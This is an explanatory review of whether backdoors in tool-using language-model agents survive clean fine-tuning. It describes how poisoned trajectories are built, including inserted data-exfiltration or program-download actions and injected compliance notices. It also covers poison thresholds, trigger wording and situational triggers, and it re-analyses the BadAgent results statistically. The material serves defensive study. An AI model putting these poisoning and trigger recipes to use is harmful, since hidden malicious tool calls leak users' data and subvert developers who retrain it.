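# Do backdoors in tool-using language-model agents survive clean fine-tuning?

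## What is a backdoored agent, and why retrain it?

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads an observation and chooses an action, then software executes the action and returns the result as the next observation. A backdoor is behavior that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a phrase in a user's request, an element on a web page or a whole situation. A backdoored agent works correctly until it encounters the trigger, then takes the malicious action its attacker chose, such as sending private data to an outside server or downloading and running a program.

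Much of the worry concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Developers who download one often intend to train it further on trustworthy data. This is called clean fine-tuning if the data contains no poisoned examples. Experiments so far have produced conflicting results on whether backdoors survive it. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, called their backdoors extremely robust to clean fine-tuning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that it reduced an attack's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%.

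### The agent loop

*AgentBench* (2023), a test suite for agents, includes a simple worked example in which a user asks how many files a certain system folder holds. The model writes a line of reasoning and a command that lists the folder's contents. Software runs the command and adds the listing to the model's input. The model then writes another command, which counts the entries with a script. The software returns 220, and the model submits that as its answer. The model produces only text, and the surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions on a real machine.

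A tool call is the text that the harness executes: an action that the model writes in a fixed format. The *AgentBench* format is a loose text layout peculiar to that test. Newer agents mostly use a stricter one, in which every tool has a name and a declared set of arguments. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) contains nearly the same exercise in this newer style, with one tool that runs scripts and another that submits the answer. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write the loop compactly:

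$$a_k = f_\theta(c_k), \qquad o_k = E(a_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k)$$

At step $k$, the model $f_\theta$ maps the context $c_k$ (the instructions, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far) to an action $a_k$. The executor $E$ carries out the action and returns an observation $o_k$. The harness then appends $a_k$ and $o_k$ to the context. The loop stops when the model writes a closing message instead of a tool call. Every call runs with the harness's privileges, which are often the user's.

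The record of one such task is a trajectory, a sequence of observations and actions $(o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)$. The file count yields three pairs: the request and the listing command; the listing and the counting command; and the number 220 and the answer. Developers collect trajectories to train agents, and an attacker can alter them. Wang and colleagues altered this example. In their version, the user's request contains a trigger, and the agent first fetches a program from an untrusted source and runs it. The agent then lists the folder, counts the entries and answers 220 as before, so a user who checked only the answer would notice nothing wrong.

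### Measuring a backdoor

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, describe the attacker's goal as a policy with two branches, a malicious one for observations that contain the trigger and a normal one for everything else. Each branch needs its own measurement. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the agent takes the malicious action, and false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it does so. In the notation of Zhan and colleagues,

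$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*]\big], \qquad \mathrm{FTR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x) = a^*]\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $x$ an ordinary input, $x_\delta$ the same input with the trigger $\delta$ inserted, and $a^*$ the malicious action. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so both quantities are plain proportions. Persistence is then how much of the ASR remains after later training: a backdoor that goes from 100% to 20% has kept a fifth of its force.

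The formulas don't specify what counts as one input, and research groups define it differently. Zhan and colleagues take 100 unfinished trajectories with the trigger and 100 matching ones without it, let the model write a single continuation for each, and count the malicious tool calls. Boisvert and colleagues let the agent work through whole tasks and count those in which it sends data to the attacker's address. An agent may meet the trigger more than once in a whole task, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Small samples also make the rates uncertain. With 100 inputs, a measured ASR of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%, and a measured FTR of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

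Neither number means much without the task success rate, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes correctly. If retraining left a model unable to write valid tool calls, ASR would fall to zero because the model could not write malicious calls either. A fall in ASR is therefore evidence that retraining removed the backdoor only if the agent can still complete ordinary tasks. The attacker also wants a high task success rate, because people are unlikely to adopt a model that fails at routine work. A high score does not show that a model is clean, though. Syros and colleagues produced backdoored models that could outperform the clean original on standard tests. Wang and colleagues reported a looser measure, the share of individual steps that the agent gets right, which can be high even when the agent fails the task.

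### Three kinds of further training

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer takes recorded trajectories of good work and adjusts the model's weights so that the recorded actions become more probable. Zhan and colleagues minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\sum_{t:\,m_t=1}\log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t})$$

where $c$ is a trajectory cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and $m_t$ equals 1 for the tokens that the agent wrote. Observations help the model predict the next action, but the model gets no penalty for failing to reproduce them. Clean trajectories do not contain the trigger, so no term in this sum directly penalizes the malicious response to it.

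Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is square with 4,096 rows, it has about 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Wang and colleagues used two variants. QLoRA compresses the fixed weights to save memory, and AdaLoRA gives more of the trainable capacity to the layers that need it. All these methods leave the attacker's weights in the model, so clean training can counteract them only through the matrices it adds.

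In reinforcement learning on task success, the developer has the agent attempt each problem several times and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, without using recorded answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each attempt against the others at the same problem, in its simplest form by subtracting the group's average reward. For software repair, Zhan and colleagues set the reward at 1 if the agent resolves the issue, at a fraction if it submits a change that resembles the correct one, and at 0 if it submits no change. This reward doesn't account for side effects, so an agent that leaked a file of passwords and then fixed the bug would still earn 1.

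### How a victim comes to run the model

Wang and colleagues consider two kinds of victim, one who runs the released weights as they are and one who fine-tunes them first. Syros and colleagues study the first kind, for whom only the ASR at release matters because the weights don't change. Their attacker publishes a retrained model with an attractive claim about its abilities, then has no control over who downloads it or which harness they run it in. Nobody can find a backdoor by reading the weights, as they might by reading source code, and nobody has an established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of one.

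A developer may instead adapt the model first. Boisvert and colleagues divide this work into obtaining a base model, gathering trajectories and fine-tuning. An attacker who supplied the base model may know nothing about the data or training schedule that follow. The developer retrains to get a better agent and has no particular threat in mind, so any protection is a by-product. That protection would be valuable because it would reach people who do not know they need it.

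Composer 2, a coding model from the programming-tool company Cursor, is a large-scale example of such adaptation. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared several open models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and chose Kimi K2.5, a 1.04-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor continued Kimi's pretraining on a mixture of mostly code and ended that stage with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions and offer the same tools as the finished product. This last stage updated all of the model's parameters, without LoRA. Moonshot welcomed the result in a public statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), and described the arrangement as an authorized commercial partnership. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 only as an example of the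 workflow and allege nothing about Kimi K2.5.

Other companies besides Cursor build on Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told congressional investigators it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that DoorDash told them it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. The investigation, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, found that such models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. These findings suggest that a great many developers now build on weights whose training they did not see, but they are not evidence that the weights contain backdoors.

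### Why retraining looked like a remedy

Neural networks tend to forget learned behavior that further training doesn't reinforce, an effect McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989 and now called catastrophic forgetting. Clean fine-tuning should make a model forget a backdoor in the same way, since the training data contains no examples of the malicious response. The defender would not have to know the trigger. Researchers tried this on image, speech and text classifiers well before anyone applied it to agents.

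In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rebuilt three published attacks. A pair of sunglasses made a face recognizer report the wrong person, a noise pattern made a speech recognizer mishear digits, and a sticky note made a traffic-sign detector misread signs. The researchers then retrained each network on clean data, both with and without first pruning it (deleting the neurons least active on clean inputs).

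| Backdoored network | ASR before | After clean fine-tuning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Accuracy on clean inputs barely changed in the face and speech networks and rose slightly for traffic signs, so the falls in ASR were not caused by a general loss of accuracy. To explain why fine-tuning sometimes failed to remove the backdoor, Liu and colleagues argued that a backdoor can reside in neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. Clean training computes no correction for a dormant neuron, so its weights don't change. This explanation fits the traffic-sign results well but the face results poorly, because the face network had clearly visible backdoor neurons of this kind and clean fine-tuning still erased the attack.

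Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, brought the question to language. Their attacker releases a poisoned version of BERT, an early language model, and the victim fine-tunes it to classify text. They also worked out when forgetting should occur. Let $\mathcal{L}_P$ be the loss on the attacker's examples, which is low while the backdoor works, and $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ the victim's loss on clean data. One step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the attacker's loss by approximately

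$$-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, this quantity is positive and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, it is near zero and the backdoor stays roughly where it was, as one would expect with dormant neurons. On this account, disuse alone does not erase a backdoor, so clean training has to act against it.

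Their experiments gave mixed results. An attack designed to survive the victim's fine-tuning still pushed nearly all triggered texts into the attacker's chosen class in sentiment classification, but only about 60% in spam detection. A cruder attack flipped 97% of the spam, but it cut the filter's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 99 to 41, and no victim would have deployed that filter. When the victim trained with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the first attack's success rate on sentiment fell from 100% to 63%, and the classifier lost less than two points of accuracy. On toxicity detection, the same change of settings left the attack at 100% when the attacker knew the victim's data.

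Attackers also adapted to fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that fine-tuning could remove backdoors from a network's higher layers, and places them in the first layers instead, where ordinary fine-tuning was meant to damage them less. Early in 2024, the *Sleeper Agents* study found that backdoors in language models could also survive safety training. When Wang and colleagues began their work, they knew of no earlier study of backdoors in agents, or of any attempt to remove one by training.

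## How is a malicious action tied to a trigger?

To tie a malicious action to a trigger, an attacker takes recordings of an agent doing good work, edits some of them so that the action follows the trigger, and fine-tunes a model on the edited and unedited recordings together. The training is ordinary SFT and can require little compute. Wang and colleagues made each of their backdoored agents on a single consumer graphics card in two to eight hours.

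### From a clean trajectory to a poisoned one

The clean trajectory of the file-counting task is $(o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), (o_3, a_3)$. Wang and colleagues turned it into

$$(o_1^\dagger, a^\dagger),\ (o', a_1),\ (o_2, a_2),\ (o_3, a_3)$$

Here $o_1^\dagger$ is the user's request with a short phrase added, $a^\dagger$ is the malicious action and $o'$ is an invented reply from the operating system. The original recording then resumes unchanged. The inserted action has the same form as every other action in the dataset, a line of reasoning followed by a command. The reasoning is that the trigger is present, so an extra step is necessary.

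SFT on this recording teaches the model to write $a^\dagger$ when the context contains $o_1^\dagger$. The resumed recording also trains the model to return to the user's task afterwards.

Boisvert and colleagues built poisoned data for two kinds of agent. One works in τ-Bench, a customer service simulation where the agent looks up and changes orders through tools. The researchers added an official-sounding privacy notice to the customer record that a tool returns, inserted a call that sends the record to an outside server, and let the agent carry on with the order. The other agent browses websites in a test called WebArena, where each training example pairs one page with the agent's next action. The researchers copied some of these examples, hid a passage of bland text in the page, and replaced the action with a call that sends the user's goal to the attacker.

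In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) had a stronger model, GPT-4, write the poisoned trajectories for their shopping agent. They gave GPT-4 requests for sneakers and an instruction to favor Adidas, then kept the trajectories that followed the instruction and scored well on the shopping task. A developer who screened this data only for task performance would have little reason to reject it.

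### Why the agent behaves normally without the trigger

The mixture of clean and poisoned examples produces the two branches of the attacker's policy. Let $w(c)$ be the share of training examples with context $c$ in which the next action is the malicious one, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to that action. The part of the average loss that depends on $p$ is

$$-\,w(c)\log p \;-\; \big(1 - w(c)\big)\log(1 - p)$$

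Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = w(c)$. If the trigger occurs in every poisoned example and in no clean one, $w$ is 1 at the step where the trigger first appears and 0 at every step without it. The model that fits the data best therefore always takes the malicious action when the trigger first appears and never takes it without the trigger, whatever fraction of the data is poisoned. Later steps of a poisoned trajectory still contain the trigger, but they also contain the earlier malicious action, and the recorded next action is normal, so the agent learns to take the malicious action once and then act normally.

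*SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool calls in open-weight agents, reports that benign data keeps a backdoor conditional on its trigger. Without benign data, training would not penalize an agent for taking the malicious action on every input. The attacker needs enough poisoned data to install the backdoor, but no more poisoned data than benign data, or the backdoor stops being hidden.

The derivation is idealized, because real contexts almost never repeat. A model has to infer from a limited number of examples which feature marks the poisoned ones, and it may pick the wrong feature. Syros and colleagues suspected that their models would learn to act on any tool result, so they paired each poisoned trajectory with a clean copy that lacked only the trigger and what followed from it. The WebArena data of Boisvert and colleagues also contains clean counterparts, because they poisoned duplicate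 steps and left the originals in the dataset.

In practice, backdoored agents separate triggered from clean inputs well. Wang and colleagues recorded no malicious actions on clean inputs in any of their 18 combinations of model, task and fine-tuning method. But their test sets were small. They held out a tenth of the data, which is about 35 of the 351 shopping trajectories. Finding no malicious actions in 35 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

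Yang and colleagues checked 200 shopping requests that did not mention sneakers. Their backdoored agents bought Adidas products in one or two of them, and every such case was a request for shoes. The model had evidently learned something closer to the trigger's meaning than its exact wording. This is a minor problem for the attacker, but it also means that a defender might set off a backdoor with a near-synonym of the trigger.

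### Triggers in the request and in the environment

Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks by how the trigger reaches the agent. In an active attack, the attacker can talk to the deployed agent and puts the trigger in the instruction. In a passive attack, the attacker cannot talk to the agent and leaves the trigger in its environment, such as on a web page the agent is likely to read. They tried one active and two passive attacks on three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, using tasks from AgentInstruct, a public collection of agent trajectories.

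| Task | Location of the trigger | Malicious action | Effect on the user's task | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Phrase in the request | Fetch and run a hostile program | Agent carries on with it | 85–100% |
| Web navigation | Invisible button in the page's code | Click the button | Agent may get stuck clicking | 91–100% |
| Web shopping | Planted product in the search results | Buy the product | Agent drops it | 94–100% |

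The ranges cover all three models and both fine-tuning methods, QLoRA and AdaLoRA. The same models had an ASR of zero before the attack.

Only the operating-system attack is hard for the user to notice. In the published shopping example, the user asks for a wireless earpiece under $130, and the agent buys a planted item listed at $10,000. The attackers wrote a reasoning line for this step in which the agent concludes that the product seems to fit the requirements. The example shows how completely a trained association can override the task, but a real attacker would presumably choose a cheaper product.

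The web-navigation test also differs considerably from real browsing. The agent picks its next action from a short list of page elements, and the researchers added the hidden button to that list. The button did nothing, but Wang and colleagues suggest that on a real page it could start a phishing attack or run code that mines cryptocurrency.

### Query, observation and thought attacks

Yang and colleagues distinguish attacks by where the trigger appears and whether the final result changes. In a query attack, the trigger is in the user's request, so the agent can go wrong from its first action. In an observation attack, the trigger is in something the environment returns, so at least one normal action comes before the malicious one. Both attacks change the final result, while a thought attack changes only the intermediate steps and leaves the final output correct.

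The experiments tested the query and observation attacks on an agent built from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In the query attack, a request for sneakers made the agent search only among Adidas products. In the observation attack, the agent searched normally but chose Adidas sneakers whenever they appeared in the results, even if another product suited the request better. Each percentage below comes from 100 test requests.

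| Poisoned trajectories | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, query attack | 37% | 51% | 73% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR, observation attack | 17% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 78% | 78% |

A clean agent scored 0% on the first test and 7% to 9% on the second, where it sometimes picked Adidas anyway. The observation attack needed more poisoned data and never reached the same rate, but it did less damage to the agent's other abilities. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the first step, which stays normal in an observation attack and so guides the later steps correctly.

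For the thought attack, the researchers used a different agent, which calls online services. Its training data included 80 translation tasks, and they varied the share that used one particular translation service. The trained agent came to prefer that service and completed about as many tasks as a clean agent. An attacker who ran the service could read the text users asked the agent to translate, and would need only one call per task to do so. The trigger is the topic of translation. The attacker can poison every example on that topic because no user expects the agent to use a different service.

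The thought attack overlaps with the other categories. In Wang and colleagues' poisoned file-counting example, the trigger is in the request, as in a query attack, but the agent still gives the right answer, as in a thought attack. It is therefore better to treat the trigger's location and the attack's visibility in the final answer as separate properties of a backdoor.

A trigger can be a situation rather than inserted text. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used as triggers the user's recorded location, the range of network addresses the user connects from, the language of the request, or a formal writing style. They mixed poisoned and benign trajectories in equal numbers and obtained an ASR of about 100% with an FTR of 0%. Such a backdoor could target users in one city or on one company's network without further effort from the attacker.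 Training too gently left no backdoor, while some harsher settings produced agents that always took the malicious action when triggered but could complete almost none of their ordinary tasks.

Triggers made of ordinary words or situations have a drawback for the attacker because they also turn up in clean data. When Yang and colleagues widened their trigger from sneakers to clothing and footwear, the ASR with 50 poisoned trajectories fell from 100% to 68% for the query attack and from 78% to 61% for the observation attack. They attribute the drop to clean trajectories in which a user asked for such goods and the agent bought another brand. In the terms of the derivation above, those examples pull $w(c)$ below 1. A victim's own training data could weaken a backdoor with a common trigger in the same way, but it is unlikely to contain an obscure trigger.

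Some attacks on agents don't change the model's weights. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts seven attacks by whether they enter through the agent's planning, memory or tools. The memory attacks plant documents in a store that the agent consults. Clean fine-tuning doesn't remove these documents, because it changes only the model. The paper also reports how often a trigger continued to influence later steps of the same run. With a GPT-based model, this happened in 78% of memory attacks, 60% of tool attacks and 44% of planning attacks. These figures measure persistence within one task, not persistence through retraining.

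### How the poison gets in

Boisvert and colleagues describe three points at which an attacker can interfere with building an agent. The most direct is the training data, where the attacker poses as a supplier of trajectories and mixes poisoned ones with good ones. The attacker needs to know what the agent's observations look like and which actions the software accepts, since a malformed call would fail, but does not need to see the model or the training run.

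The researchers tested this on τ-Bench with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The clean data came from a larger model that served simulated customers, and they kept only the 4,000 samples in which it succeeded. They added 200 poisoned samples. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture leaked customer data in 99.7% of test tasks. It completed 35% of its tasks, compared with 42% after fine-tuning on clean data alone and 23% before any fine-tuning, so a developer who compared it only with the original model would see a clear improvement.

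The association also carried over to tasks that the poisoned data did not cover. The poisoned trajectories all came from a retail store, yet the same model leaked data in 82% of airline tasks. At a poisoning rate of 50%, the figure was 98%.

Attackers can also train a backdoor into a model before publishing its weights. They can poison the model even earlier, through the raw text used for pretraining, as in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026).

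Environment poisoning, the third route, requires no access to the data or the model. Many developers collect trajectories automatically. They let a strong "teacher" model work in a real or simulated environment, record what it does and train a smaller "student" model on the recordings. An attacker who controls a web page or a tool in that environment can show the teacher an observation

$$o^\dagger = (o, t, j)$$

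where $o$ is the normal content, $t$ is the trigger and $j$ is a prompt injection, text that instructs the model to take the malicious action. If the teacher obeys, the pipeline records $(o^\dagger, a^\dagger)$ as an example of good work. A prompt injection ordinarily affects one run of one agent. In this case the student learns the response and repeats it for every user who later meets the same text.

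For τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues put the injection into the output of a tool that appeared to log regulatory compliance. The resulting dataset contained 200 poisoned samples out of 4,000. The WebArena attack was harder because the collection method includes quality control. Hundreds of agents explore websites, one model infers what goal each recorded session could have served, and another discards the recordings that make little sense. Even so, 1,242 poisoned samples reached a dataset of about 54,000.

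| Test | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning | Task success before | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 17% | 100% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| WebArena | 41% | 91.65% | 0.6% | 16.3% |

The first column shows that the student obeyed the injected text in a minority of tasks before fine-tuning. Training on the poisoned recordings raised the rate steeply, so the student's prior tendency to obey doesn't fully explain the result. However, the researchers inserted the entire text again at test time, including its instructions. They therefore showed that the student had become far more obedient to one known injection, but not that an innocent-looking trigger would suffice by itself. Some of the increase on WebArena may also reflect general improvement, since the student could barely operate a browser before fine-tuning and may have failed to carry out instructions of any kind.

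### How much poison does it take?

Boisvert and colleagues found that a backdoor on τ-Bench needed about 100 poisoned trajectories to work reliably. The ASR was 0% with 40, 1% with 80 and 97% with 100, which is 2.5% of the clean data. On WebArena, 225 poisoned samples was the smallest number that produced any success, and 454, or 1% of the data, gave an ASR of 99.1%. One plausible reason for these sharp thresholds is that an agent usually outputs its most probable action. The probability of the malicious action can therefore rise steadily during training with little effect on the ASR until it exceeds that of the normal action.

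Developers could dilute poisoned data by adding clean data, so it matters whether a backdoor's installation depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. *SilentCall* tested this with 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, varying the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately and counting a backdoor as installed if its ASR reached 90%. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000. Grouping the same runs by share showed no steady trend.

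Yang and colleagues added about 3,800 general conversations to the training set while keeping the 50 poisoned trajectories, which reduced the poisoned share from 2.6% to 0.9%. The query attack still succeeded 99% of the time, though the observation attack's success rate fell from 78% to 64%. Adding clean data during the poisoned training run therefore protects only weakly against these attacks.

The number of poisoned trajectories needed to plant a backdoor varies between agents. Forty were enough for the sneaker attack on Llama 2, while *SilentCall* needed around a thousand. Syros and colleagues had no success in unfamiliar code repositories, even with roughly 240 poisoned trajectories, equal to 10% of their clean data. These experiments differ in model, trigger, malicious action and training method, so comparing them does not show which difference explains the results.

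Wang and colleagues varied the share of poison instead, using the 6-billion-parameter model ChatGLM3. Their results depend heavily on the method of fine-tuning.

| Task | Method | ASR at 20% poison | ASR at 60% | ASR at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | AdaLoRA | 35.0% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Operating system | QLoRA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web shopping | AdaLoRA | 86.1% | 94.4% | 100% |
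| Web shopping | QLoRA | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Web navigation | AdaLoRA | 91.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Web navigation | QLoRA | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With QLoRA, the lowest ratio was enough for every task, but with AdaLoRA, the operating-system backdoor was still getting stronger at the highest. The last column calls for caution. Its figures are identical to those in the main results, which Wang and colleagues describe as coming from data with 50% poison, so one of the two labels must be wrong. If the column did represent training without any clean trajectories, it would be surprising that the agents never misfired on clean inputs. This problem does not affect the comparison between 20% and 60%.

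In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, model size mattered only for the smallest model. With 5% poison on τ-Bench, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an ASR of 47%, while the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions all reached 99.7%. The small model caught up at 25% poison. The choice of malicious action also mattered. A WebArena agent trained to visit the attacker's website instead of sending out data visited it in 69% of tasks, but completed only 5% of its ordinary work because the visit took it away from the page it needed.

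The wording of the trigger had a larger effect than either. Boisvert and colleagues compared a natural-language passage about web accessibility with a string of random-looking identifiers, both about 100 tokens long. At 5% poison, the ASR was 98.2% for the natural passage and 8.4% for the random string. Increasing the poison to 25% raised the random string's ASR to 59%, but the agent's task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. The gap was about as large with 500-token triggers, where the ASR at 5% poison was 90.9% for natural text and 0.6% for random text.

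They think a model needs more examples to connect a random string with an action because the string lacks the linguistic patterns the model has already learned. The random strings may also not have stood out among the session codes and similar identifiers that fill web pages. On either explanation, the triggers that are easiest to teach also look the most like ordinary page content to a person reading the data.

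## What did the first retraining experiment find?

The first attempt to remove an agent backdoor by clean fine-tuning had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues retrained their backdoored agents on trustworthy trajectories, and the agents still took the malicious action in 94% to 100% of triggered tasks on average. This is good evidence that a backdoor can survive some clean training, but much weaker evidence about clean training in general, because the experiment was small and the paper does not report how intensively the agents were retrained.

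### Backdoor training, then clean training

The experiment used ChatGLM3-6B, AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-13B. The AgentLM models are versions of Llama 2 already trained for agent work. For each of two tasks, operating-system work and web shopping, Wang and colleagues split the trajectories into four parts with no overlap: 50% for backdoor training, 30% for clean fine-tuning, 10% for testing with the trigger and 10% for testing without it. They trained each agent on the backdoor part, then on the clean part, and measured the ASR after each stage.

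Both stages used QLoRA on chosen layers. Someone who downloads a backdoored model would not normally know which layers the attacker chose, so Wang and colleagues tested one defender who knew and one who didn't. One might expect the informed defender to do better, because they could retrain the same layers the attacker had changed on clean data.

| Task | Defender knows the layers | ASR before | ASR after | Correct steps on clean tasks, before | Correct steps on clean tasks, after |
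|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Yes | 98.3% | 100.0% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Operating system | No | 98.3% | 96.7% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Web shopping | Yes | 94.5% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Web shopping | No | 95.4% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 92.1% |

Each figure is an average over the three models. The lowest individual ASR after clean fine-tuning was 90.0%, for AgentLM-13B on the operating-system task with an uninformed defender. No agent took the malicious action without the trigger before or after retraining.

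### How many test cases were there?

The individual scores behind these averages suggest that the operating-system task had 20 triggered test cases and the shopping task had 36. The operating-system scores are all 90%, 95% or 100%, in steps of 5 points, which is one case in 20. The shopping scores are all 91.7%, 94.4%, 97.2% or 100%, in steps of about 2.8 points, which is one case in 36.

These numbers are inferred, since the paper does not state them, but the size of the dataset supports them. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the AgentInstruct collection with 195 operating-system and 351 shopping trajectories. A tenth of each is 19.5 and 35.1, which round up to 20 and 36.

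The inference fits poorly with the paper's statement that every result is the mean of five runs. Five runs on 20 tasks make 100 attempts, so their mean could be any whole percentage. On shopping, the mean could move in steps of about 0.6 points. The experiment produced 24 scores on triggered tasks, half before retraining and half after. Thirteen are below 100%, and all thirteen fall exactly on the coarser steps.

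That would be an unlikely coincidence if the five runs had differed. Either they all gave the same count, or the published scores come from single runs. Identical runs are the less likely explanation, because Wang and colleagues attribute some fluctuations elsewhere in their results to the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choices. Even five different runs would have reused the same 20 tasks, so they would be little evidence of how the agent behaves on others.

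Converting the percentages back into counts gives the following results, before and after clean fine-tuning.

| Task | Defender knows the layers | ChatGLM3-6B | AgentLM-7B | AgentLM-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system, out of 20 | Yes | 19 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 |
| Operating system, out of 20 | No | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 19 → 18 |
| Web shopping, out of 36 | Yes | 36 → 34 | 33 → 33 | 33 → 35 |
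| Web shopping, out of 36 | No | 36 → 35 | 33 → 33 | 34 → 34 |

The agents took the malicious action in 323 of 336 triggered tests before clean fine-tuning and in 322 afterwards. Across the twelve comparisons, seven scores stayed the same, three fell and two rose, none by more than two tests. The shopping average fell from 94.5% to 94.4% only because it was calculated from rounded figures, since the count was 102 out of 108 both times.

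Scores also differed by one case before any clean training. ChatGLM3-6B scored 19 out of 20 in one version of the operating-system attack and 20 out of 20 in the other. Changes this small after retraining are therefore not evidence of an effect, and neither is the small gap between the informed and uninformed defenders.

### How much could the test have missed?

Suppose an agent takes the malicious action with probability $p$ on each triggered task, independently of the others. The chance that it does so on all 20 is $p^{20}$. The lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 2.5%:

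$$p = 0.025^{1/20} \approx 0.83$$

A perfect score on the operating-system task is compatible with a true ASR as low as about 83%, and a score of 36 out of 36 with one as low as about 90%. The lowest result, 18 out of 20, is compatible with a true ASR from about 68% to 99%. Retraining could therefore have reduced some agents' true ASR by ten points or more without the test detecting it. Combining the three models' results gives less precision than 336 independent trials would, because the models presumably all faced the same tasks.

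ASR can also hide a partial weakening of a backdoor, just as it can hide the backdoor's gradual growth during poisoned training. Clean training could lower the probability of the malicious action from 99% to 60% and leave the ASR almost unchanged. Further clean training might then remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues did not report these probabilities, so their results do not show whether the backdoors were as strong after retraining as before.

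But small samples cannot explain why later experiments found much lower survival. Zhan and colleagues, for instance, measured an ASR of 20% after clean SFT of a 7-billion-parameter model. An agent with a true rate of 20% would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of taking the malicious action in at least 18 of 20 tests, so the backdoors in Wang and colleagues' experiment did survive the training they received.

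### How intensive was the clean training?

The clean stage used little data. It trained on 30 percent of the collection, which is about 58 operating-system trajectories and 105 shopping trajectories. These contain roughly 225 and 390 agent actions, based on the average lengths that Zeng and colleagues report. The backdoor stage used two-thirds more trajectories, about 97 for operating-system tasks and 175 for shopping.

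Wang and colleagues don't report the learning rate or the number of epochs (passes through the data) for the clean fine-tuning stage. These settings can determine the outcome, as Kurita and colleagues found with text classifiers.

Batch size, the number of examples the model processes between weight updates, matters especially with so little data. Zeng and colleagues trained AgentLM in batches of 64. At that size, one pass through 58 trajectories would be a single update. Wang and colleagues used one consumer graphics card and probably smaller batches, which would mean more updates, but we can't tell from their paper how many.

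The results suggest that the clean stage changed the agents very little. In two of the twelve comparisons, both with AgentLM on shopping, retraining changed none of the four published figures, which are the ASR and the share of correct steps, each measured with and without the trigger. Retraining also did little to improve the agents on clean tasks, where the average share of correct steps rose by 3.4 points in one row of the first table and by 0.6 points or less in the others.

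One likely reason is that Zeng and colleagues had already trained AgentLM on AgentInstruct, the collection from which Wang and colleagues took their clean trajectories. When a model already predicts its training examples well, the gradients are small and the weights hardly change. By Kurita and colleagues' approximation, such small gradients also leave the backdoor roughly unchanged. Developers who adapt a model to unfamiliar tools or to their own company's code would probably change its weights more.

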